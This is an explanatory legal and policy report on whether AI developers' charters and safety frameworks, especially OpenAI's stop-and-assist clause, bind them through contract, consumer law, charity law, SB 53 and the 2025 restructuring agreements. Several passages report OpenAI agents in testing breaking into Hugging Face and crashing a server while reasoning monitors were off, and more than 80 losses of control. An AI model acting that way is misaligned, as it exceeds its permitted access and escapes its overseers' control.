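| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | No | The board, after consulting the Trust | Before the change |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (since February 2026) | Delay if far ahead, or if all relevant competitors are careful | No | The board, after consulting the Trust | On or before the day of the change |
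| Google, AI Principles (2018) | Never build weapons or certain surveillance tools | No | Google | None promised |
| Google, AI Principles (2025) | None | No | Google | None promised |
| Safe Superintelligence, founding statement (2024) | None | No | The company | None promised |

Developers have revised these promises in roughly three ways. The first is to replace the old text openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it explained its rewrite at length and kept the old versions online. The second is to delete a promise quietly, as xAI did when it dropped its public benefit status and OpenAI did when it removed "safely" from its tax filings. Google's revision falls somewhere between these two, since it announced new principles without drawing attention to what it had cut. The third is to publish a new document without making clear whether an earlier promise still counts, as OpenAI did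 with its 2026 principles. Zuckerberg's letter left the status of his case for open models similarly unclear.

Open replacement is the most useful form of revision for outsiders, because they can compare the texts and dispute the reasons, but it is also the most embarrassing for the company. Mowshowitz notes that nearly all mainstream coverage treated Anthropic's rewrite as a retreat from its core safety promises, while xAI's change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. A developer that saw both may conclude that it is safer not to announce changes.

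Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, so no one had time to object beforehand. The previous version had promised publication before any change, but the new one relaxed that rule to allow publication on the same day.

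## Is a published charter legally binding?

A published charter is not legally binding by itself. A company can generally rewrite its own web pages whenever it likes, so earlier notice would not have helped Anthropic's critics much. A charter gains legal force only if somebody relies on it in a way the law protects, or if another document or a statute makes the company accountable for it. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware give its Charter some support of this kind, but much less for the promise to help a rival than for the Charter as a whole.

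### A promise on a web page

A contract normally requires an exchange, and nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for publishing the Charter. A rival such as Anthropic could not sue OpenAI for help simply because it had come close to AGI. A member of the public could not sue to enforce the Charter either, even though OpenAI writes in it that its primary duty is to humanity.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the stop-and-assist clause might try this argument. But courts usually require the promise to be clear and definite, and OpenAI left the specifics of the clause to "case-by-case agreements". A researcher who won would probably get compensation for lost pay, but OpenAI could go on competing.

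### Statements that mislead consumers or investors

Consumer protection law does not depend on a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Consumers themselves can't sue under the FTC's statute.

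In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry covers misleading claims about safety (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*), and the agency asked for some of the companies' marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). None of these reports mentions a charter, but the FTC could in principle treat one as a claim to customers. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed one possible obstacle, because the FTC has only limited power over genuine nonprofits and the for-profit company now has to publish the Charter. Such a case could still be hard to make, since few people choose a chatbot because of what its maker would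 do late in a race to AGI.

State attorneys general have similar powers and have already gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight states brought a consumer protection case in October.

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is the most relevant to charters, because it challenges what OpenAI told the public about how it develops its models. The suit followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal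 policies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) explains that one of the two claims uses a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, against both the Foundation and the company, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Court-ordered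 changes could matter more to OpenAI than either penalty. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused California of singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Assurances about monitoring are easier to challenge as deceptive than the stop-and-assist clause, because a state can check whether the monitors were running, while the clause promises future conduct. To show that the clause was deceptive, a state would probably need evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise or had secretly made it harder to keep. The veto over mergers that Microsoft reportedly obtained in 2019 could help show this. A company can usually avoid a deception claim by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge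 to pause.

Securities law may soon matter more, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Buyers in such an offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration documents without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But courts tend to dismiss complaints about vaguely optimistic corporate statements, and much of the Charter would fall into that category.

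Most investors would lose money if OpenAI honored the stop-and-assist clause, so they would be more likely to sue because the company hadn't warned them that it might honor the clause than because it broke the promise. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a good reason to list the clause among the risks in the registration documents and to explain how seriously the company takes it. That disclosure would tell outsiders more than OpenAI has so far.

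### Contracts and Microsoft's AGI term

A contract is a firmer basis for a promise than a published charter because each party can sue if the other breaks it. OpenAI's 2019 agreements with investors and employees put the Charter's aims ahead of their financial stakes. These terms mostly protected OpenAI against investors who might complain about lost profits, and did not give a rival the right to demand help.

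OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached much more definite consequences to AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) followed the term through seven years of announcements. In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The contract was private, and the only public definition of AGI at that point was the one in the Charter. Judging whether a system meets that definition is difficult, and tens of billions of dollars could eventually depend on the answer.

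The two companies later adopted a financial test in their 2023 agreement, setting a profit threshold of $100 billion, roughly the total owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. This was easier to measure than the Charter's definition but had little to do with it. A system could do most human jobs without earning OpenAI that much, for example if competitors pushed prices down.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also gave Microsoft its rights to AGI itself.

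On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the related process were unchanged. On 27 April, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and capped the total. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

Unlike the stop-and-assist clause, the AGI term always had a party with a financial reason to insist on an answer about whether its condition had been met, and from 2025 it also had somebody to decide. But the term lasted only as long as both companies wanted it. The public, which arguably had the most to lose when Microsoft gained rights to AGI, was not a party to the contract.

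### Charity law

Charity law requires the OpenAI Foundation's directors to follow the purpose clause in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The 2020 version, which 80,000 Hours quotes, gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". It adds that the nonprofit may support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. Ebrahim's complaint that the mission omits safety is true of the one-sentence version, but the longer clause mentions safety, so an attorney general would have some wording to cite.

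This clause does not define AGI, so a court would need other evidence of what the term means. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI took the definition from the Charter. A month earlier, Not For Private Gain had cited the Charter as evidence that the mission comes before competition and profit. As evidence, the Charter can affect a case even though nobody can sue solely for a breach of it.

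Suppose a careful rival was about to build AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit directors let the company keep competing because stopping would hurt its investors. An attorney general could use the Charter to argue that they had put profit ahead of the charity's purpose. The directors could reply that they honestly thought humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first. Courts usually defer to honest, informed decisions by directors, so the attorney general would need evidence of a conflict of interest or carelessness. Directors who had never discussed whether the Charter required the company to stop competing would be easier to challenge than directors who had considered it and decided that it did not.

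Charity law used to constrain more of OpenAI's business, because the nonprofit managed all of it. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, its December 2024 case for restructuring, OpenAI complained that its board was not allowed to consider investors' interests directly. Since October 2025, the charitable duties of the nonprofit's directors have mainly covered a narrower set of decisions, such as whom to appoint to the company's board and when to require safeguards.

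### The company's certificate of incorporation

The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI Group PBC is the strongest of these legal bases, because the company's directors must obey it and can't rewrite the mission without the Foundation's approval. The certificate includes the rule that the mission comes first on safety and security issues, but it doesn't include the Charter.

Shareholders can sue on OpenAI's behalf if directors neglect these duties, but while the company remains private, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. That stake was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is lower, so a small fund that cared about AI safety could afford to bring a case. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer interviewed by 80,000 Hours, thinks the safety rule would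 make such a case easier to win than one against an ordinary public benefit corporation.

The shareholders would be enforcing the mission, using the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires. They would also have to want to enforce it. The Foundation owns far more than 2%, but most of its directors sit on the board they would be suing.

### What the 2025 memorandum requires

After a campaign by outside groups, California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for the terms in the memorandum. Several of the memorandum's paragraphs affect the Charter.

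| Paragraph | Term | Consequence for the Charter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The company will publish the Charter | OpenAI would breach the agreement by taking the page down |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | If helping a rival is such an issue, directors can't refuse because investors would lose money |
| 11 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | The committee can stop a model, but this paragraph does not let it order help for a rival |
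| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes | Edits to the Charter are not on the list |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes | The attorney general has a court to go to |
| 25 | The memorandum contains all the agreed terms | Officials' remarks about the Charter's importance add no obligations |
| 27 | Only both parties together can end the agreement | OpenAI can't withdraw on its own |

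Under paragraph 4, the company "will publish" the Charter, which is plainly an obligation. The paragraph adds that the Charter "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This may be a promise to use the principles or just a description of the document. The attorney general has a reasonable argument that it is a promise, because the paragraph appears in a list introduced by "It is therefore agreed". OpenAI could answer that it agreed only to publish the Charter.

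The paragraph is also unclear about edits to the Charter, which it refers to "as published at" OpenAI's web address. If that means the October 2025 text, OpenAI would breach the agreement by deleting the stop-and-assist clause, but if it means whatever appears at the address, OpenAI could delete the clause and still comply. The first reading is more sensible, since the second would let OpenAI replace the Charter with a blank page. But the attorney general could easily have removed the doubt by adding the Charter to paragraph 19, which requires OpenAI to give notice before moving its headquarters out of California.

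The company that must publish the Charter is not named as a party to the memorandum, which the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation signed before the company existed in its new form. A suit for breach would therefore most naturally be against the Foundation, which could be expected to use its control over the company to remedy the breach.

A Delaware Department of Justice press release uses a little stronger wording than California's, listing among OpenAI's commitments that the company's mission will include "using the principles" in the Charter to carry it out. However, the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes from the two agreements closely resembles California's wording. Delaware's formal document is a statement of no objection issued by the attorney general's office alone, while California has an agreement signed by both sides. Delaware's main leverage is that it made OpenAI's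 commitments a condition of its decision not to object. An official there told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was one of the key concessions the office had won, which suggests that the office would at least take a breach seriously.

California's decision not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having given the state accurate information and left out no important facts. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta can't cancel the memorandum alone, but he could argue that one of its conditions had failed. Courts might be reluctant to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on for months or years.

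### Is the stop-and-assist clause binding?

Supporters of the 2025 agreements disagree about how the agreements affected the clause. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours episode, the Charter, including the clause, "remains binding". In the episode itself, host Rob Wiblin is more cautious, saying OpenAI is "kind of required" to follow the Charter. Whitmer says he would have liked some of the Charter to be in the company's certificate. Not For Private Gain, whose statement he co-wrote, believes that OpenAI has recommitted to the clause but that only the certificate could make the clause legally binding on the company.

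The texts support Not For Private Gain more than the episode summary, although the paper's position is slightly too strict. A company can be bound by its certificate or by an agreement that an attorney general can enforce. If OpenAI deleted the clause or announced that it would never honour it, either state would have a respectable case that the company had broken its word. A duty to stop competing with Anthropic on a particular day would be much harder to enforce. A court would first have to decide whether Anthropic was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and then what help OpenAI owed it. Judges seldom order companies to carry out promises that leave so much to later agreement.

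An attorney general might have more success with a smaller demand, such as that OpenAI's directors consider whether the trigger has been met, or negotiate in good faith with a rival that appears to meet it. Courts sometimes enforce duties to negotiate in good faith. The attorney general's office is also entitled to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year, so it can ask about the clause without suing. Whitmer expects the attorneys general to use the Charter as a guide in this work even if OpenAI doesn't.

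So far, outsiders have applied a very low standard for compliance. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as compliant with the Charter term because the page was still online and still contained the clause. The group found much better evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

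### How SB 53 makes safety frameworks enforceable

California has given published safety frameworks a legal force that charters lack. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages those risks. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

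The law avoids most of the difficulties of enforcing the Charter. The attorney general does not have to prove that a customer relied on the framework, that anyone signed a contract or that the developer breached a charitable duty. A developer violates the statute if it breaks the framework it published. The law also covers companies without a nonprofit parent, including Anthropic and Google.

However, the developer still writes most of the promises, and the risk of penalties gives it a reason to promise less. For example, in its older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators and applies its rules to models it uses internally. Not For Private Gain points out that in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53, the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and that most of the rules cover models released externally.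 But the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

OpenAI has also kept the Preparedness Framework, so the stricter promises remain public even if breaking them does not carry the same penalties. These promises may have some indirect legal force, since a company that falsely claims to follow a framework could be making a misleading statement about risk. Some critics claim that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex earlier in 2026.

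A developer could put a promise like the stop-and-assist clause into its SB 53 framework, where the attorney general could enforce it directly. But SB 53 does not require developers to promise anything about their rivals, and a $1 million penalty would be trivial compared with what OpenAI would lose if it stopped competing.

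## How did outside groups use the Charter to contest OpenAI's restructuring?

In legal disputes, the Charter has so far been most useful as evidence. In 2025, lawyers, former employees and California nonprofits tried to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the nonprofit's control, and some of them cited the Charter to show what the nonprofit's legal purpose required. OpenAI cited different sentences from it in response. The nonprofit kept control and OpenAI kept the stop-and-assist clause, but the nonprofit lost its rights to govern AGI and to collect all profits above a cap.

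### The plan and its opponents

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares, hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI did not say whether the new company would follow the Charter.

Encode, an AI policy group, filed a brief that month in Elon Musk's existing lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode (2024) argued that OpenAI and its board had made "binding commitments to the public" to develop safe and beneficial technology, and that ending the nonprofit's control would undermine those commitments. The judge accepted the brief, but Musk did not get the injunction he wanted.

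On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition*, 2025). In its announcement, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the San Francisco Foundation valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, the value investors had just placed on the entire company.

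Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case to hear them. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). They also appealed to the Charter's commitments and to the trust of people who had joined or donated because of them (MLex, 2025, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*). The judge refused their brief.

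Not For Private Gain (2025) made the most detailed use of the Charter in an open letter dated 17 April to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees signed it. One of the former employees, Jacob Hilton, had cited the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's defence three years earlier. Fortune reported that the group also sent the letter to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

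The California coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI, wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent nonprofit, an idea LAist traces to the earlier case of Blue Cross of California. Not For Private Gain instead wanted the existing nonprofit to stay in charge of the company. A fully independent charity would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

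### The legal argument

Not For Private Gain began with the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and not to "the private gain of any person". The group reads building AGI as one way to pursue this purpose, not the purpose itself.

The group next relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a corporation created for a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is outside the corporation's powers. According to the group, such an action is not binding even if directors with no personal stake approve it.

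To show that giving up control would be such a threat, the group argued that no amount of money could replace control of a leading AI developer, because the nonprofit could no longer buy that much influence elsewhere. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. The attorneys general would also lose much of their power, because they supervise charities and not public benefit corporations. To protect the public, they had to act before the nonprofit gave up control.

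The Charter supported the claim that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's purpose. Delaware courts look beyond the wording of a certificate of incorporation only if it is ambiguous, while California courts are readier to consider outside evidence. Not For Private Gain treated the wording as plain but also prepared for a court to disagree. OpenAI could have argued that to fulfil its purpose it had to win the race to build AGI, so anything that helped it compete also served the mission. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Charter, in which OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if it helps somebody else succeed and promises to stop competing in some circumstances.

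The group also quoted Altman's 2018 remark about the Charter: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that." A court would not treat this as a contract, but the remark makes it awkward for OpenAI to complain when outsiders quote the Charter.

Not For Private Gain also used the clause to answer an argument about China. OpenAI had told the White House that American AI needed to stay ahead of China's. The group replied that if that was true, OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. This goes beyond the clause, which covers only a careful project that is close to AGI, but it is a fair challenge to the assumption that whatever makes OpenAI stronger is also good for its mission.

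The argument was weakest on whether humanity would be better off if OpenAI stayed ahead, because courts usually leave that kind of judgement to directors. The group listed reasons to doubt this, including rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team.

### Was keeping control enough?

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in a second letter that control alone would not protect the mission, because the new company's directors would have different legal duties.

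Before the restructuring, the for-profit company's operating agreement (the contract setting out how its owners would run it) gave the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also managed the company directly, so an attorney general could enforce this duty by holding the nonprofit's directors to their own duties. The Charter therefore had more legal force then than it does now.

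The nonprofit could fire directors of the new company who gave too much weight to profit, but their replacements would also have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might feel obliged to make the same choice. The group knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission. It therefore asked the attorneys general to have OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission and the Charter into the new company's certificate. It also wanted the nonprofit, or an equally strong independent body, to have enough power to enforce that duty.

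### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California coalition's petition but not to Not For Private Gain. Their 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (15 May 2025), uses the Charter to define AGI, to state the mission, and to show that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It does not mention the stop-and-assist clause.

The lawyers argued that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without far more money. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT model, released two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and Meta up to $65 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and those who invested had made their money conditional on changing it. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with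 no charitable mission might control AGI.

The former employees had written their brief to defend OpenAI's 2019 structure, which the company was about to replace, and had called that structure a "fundamental safeguard". The lawyers quoted this praise to show that the nonprofit had taken on investors before without betraying its purpose.

Some of the legal replies were stronger. The lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's main assets were its financial interests in the business, and that it had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred in 2019. They also rejected the coalition's comparison with nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, because California had relied in those cases on a law written specifically for health facilities. They cited Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, as another charity that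 controls a business.

They were less fair to the petitioners. They criticised the coalition for claiming that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but, as *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* points out, this described the plan fairly when the coalition filed its petition. They also wrote that the coalition's positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall, and named Musk nearly 20 times. Not For Private Gain replied that it had taken no money from any competitor, including Musk.

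The lawyers said least about the issue raised in Not For Private Gain's second letter. They conceded that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but did not explain why balancing would serve the mission better than putting the mission first. The "cutting edge" sentence is a good argument for raising money but a poor one for giving investors' interests more weight, because OpenAI presents technical leadership in the Charter as a way of serving the mission. The lawyers' best reply was that investors were insisting on a new structure, and that a nonprofit in charge of a failing company would have little influence over AGI.

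### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general secured 20 concessions in October 2025. The table compares the result with the six safeguards from the old structure that Not For Private Gain had asked them to protect.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
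| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Partly, through the Foundation's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Reportedly no | Lost |
| Most directors are independent | Not mentioned | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No by default | Lost |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist clause | Not mentioned | Yes, as part of the Charter |

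The Delaware official who spoke of "one of the key concessions" was referring to the whole Charter, so it is unclear how much the office cared about the stop-and-assist clause. But OpenAI had not offered to keep the Charter in its original plan, and Not For Private Gain had specifically asked for the clause, so the campaign probably deserves some credit for the clause's survival.

Not For Private Gain called the loss of nonprofit governance of AGI "poignant". Under the old structure, the nonprofit could have refused to sell AGI or given control of it to a government. The Foundation can now block a release on safety grounds and replace the company's directors, but it has no general right to decide what happens to AGI. The group recognised that such a right would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

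Whether the nonprofit loses out from the removal of the profit caps depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose that investors' and employees' capped returns added up to $1 trillion. (OpenAI has not published the real figure.) If the company earned $1 trillion for its owners over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received roughly nothing under the caps, but would get $260 billion from its new 26% stake. If the company earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would get only $2.6 trillion from its stake. On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with the stake only if OpenAI earns less than about $1.35 trillion.

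The public therefore does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse if it earns the enormous sums that the caps were designed for. OpenAI argued that caps made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. If that is right, OpenAI is less likely to earn such sums, and the nonprofit has lost less.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, even though its Safety and Security Committee is supposed to decide when a release should wait.

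### Musk v. Altman

Musk instead sued to enforce OpenAI's founding promises, arguing that the nonprofit he had helped to found and fund was abandoning its charitable purpose. A central question was whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them only for the purpose he gave them for. In April 2025, California's Department of Justice refused to let him sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his own rights.

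The Charter was less useful to Musk than to the other critics. OpenAI published it two months after he left the board, so it could not show what the founders had promised him when he first donated. Not For Private Gain did not have this problem because it argued about the meaning of the nonprofit's purpose, not a promise to one donor.

Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's early promises were binding or whether the company had broken them. On appeal, he would have to overturn the finding about timing before a court could consider the promises. Time limits of this kind generally depend on when a person knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so Musk's delay does not prevent them from suing, although they may face their own time limits.

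The trial still helped OpenAI's other critics, because it produced documents and sworn testimony that they could not have obtained themselves. According to Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI used this evidence to ask Bonta to revisit his deal, seeking an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

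### Has OpenAI kept to the agreement?

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain named five signs that would show OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. OpenAI has clearly shown one by appointing Paul Christiano, who has relevant expertise, as a Foundation director. As of September 2026, it had not shown two others: the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee had its own staff. The last two were that directors who sit on both boards would keep their roles separate and that OpenAI would tell the public more. Outsiders can't judge how well directors separate their roles without more information from OpenAI. The company's first annual report on its mission was due in late October, but no published copy has been found.

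In September 2026, Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms of the agreements. It found the company compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with three, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

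The group's main evidence on that rule was the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. These events are good evidence of carelessness, but they do not show that directors put profit first, or even that they knew about these decisions.

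Not For Private Gain has had less success in finding out what OpenAI thinks of the stop-and-assist clause. In April 2025 it urged the attorneys general to ask whether the new company would recommit to the clause, and whether OpenAI believed that other leading developers were not aligned with its mission. The second question is awkward for OpenAI, which would have to either concede that a rival meets one of the clause's conditions or explain why it doesn't. In November 2025 the group asked OpenAI to disclose immediately how it would carry out the clause, and it repeated the request in September 2026. OpenAI is not known to have answered. It could have done so without naming a rival or revealing secrets, for example by saying which board would make the decision, so the most likely explanation is that it has no plan.

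### The critics' report card

In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*. The report is unsigned, but EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly wrote it, because it quotes from a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the quotation almost exactly matches EyesOnOpenAI's description of its own letter.

The writers overstate OpenAI's obligations in two places. They say that the agreement requires OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, but the company's directors must do so only in safety and security decisions. They also say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the relevant paragraph, the company must supply the Foundation with people and resources, but the committee is not singled out. If the committee is short of staff, the company may have broken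 the agreement by providing too little, or the Foundation may not have asked for enough.

Other criticisms in the report card are also too strong. It claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring, but it later says the four closures happened over roughly two years, so some must have come before the mission changed. It calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, made at the last minute, but OpenAI made the appointment seven weeks before the deadline and chose a safety expert, which the memorandum did not require.

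The report card is more persuasive on conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look into the contract.

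Critics could make more use of the Charter here, because its promise to minimise conflicts of interest applies now, however close anyone is to AGI. OpenAI might reply that the Cerebras contract was a good one and that people with stakes in the company took no part in the decision. An attorney general could check both points much more easily than whether Anthropic is about to build AGI.

Bonta has since sued OpenAI, but not over the Charter or the memorandum, and he could have brought the same claims against a company that had never published a charter. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The campaigners had been making a similar criticism to him since 2025.

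## How have campaigners used developers' promises to demand a pause?

Some campaigners want developers to stop building more powerful AI, at least for a while. They have quoted companies' words against them, asked chief executives for a new promise to pause, and cited broken promises as a reason not to leave safety to the companies. The groups that fought OpenAI's restructuring, by contrast, wanted to keep existing safeguards and mostly took their case to state officials.

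### Quoting a company's own words

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt what the group calls "dangerous frontier AI" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name.

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI and a smaller group called No AGI protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. PauseAI's announcement (2024) misquoted the mission in OpenAI's Charter, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at "all" economically valuable work instead of "most". PauseAI objected to the mission itself, not to any failure by OpenAI to pursue it, arguing that many people find meaning in their work and do not want AGI to do it for them.

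PauseAI had a better case on two other statements. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted that wording without an announcement. A week later, TIME reported that OpenAI would work with the Pentagon. PauseAI wanted OpenAI to end the relationship, and argued that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical limits "out of convenience". It also cited an interview in which Altman said that developers should brake if they did not fully understand how their models were improving. PauseAI concluded that it was time to brake, because Altman had said elsewhere that predicting new models' abilities was a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's staff.

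That argument resembles the one in the March 2026 blog post that called on OpenAI to surrender the race. Both used Altman's remarks to show that a condition from OpenAI had been met. But a remark in an interview is a much weaker commitment than the Charter. The deleted policy was the more damaging example because anyone could compare the old text with the new one.

PauseAI did not quote the stop-and-assist clause in 2024. Not For Private Gain has pressed OpenAI on the clause in letters to officials, and the 2026 blog post made the case to the public, but neither is a protest movement. The clause is also an awkward slogan for people who want a pause, because if OpenAI honoured it, its staff would help Anthropic or Google build AGI, perhaps sooner than either could alone.

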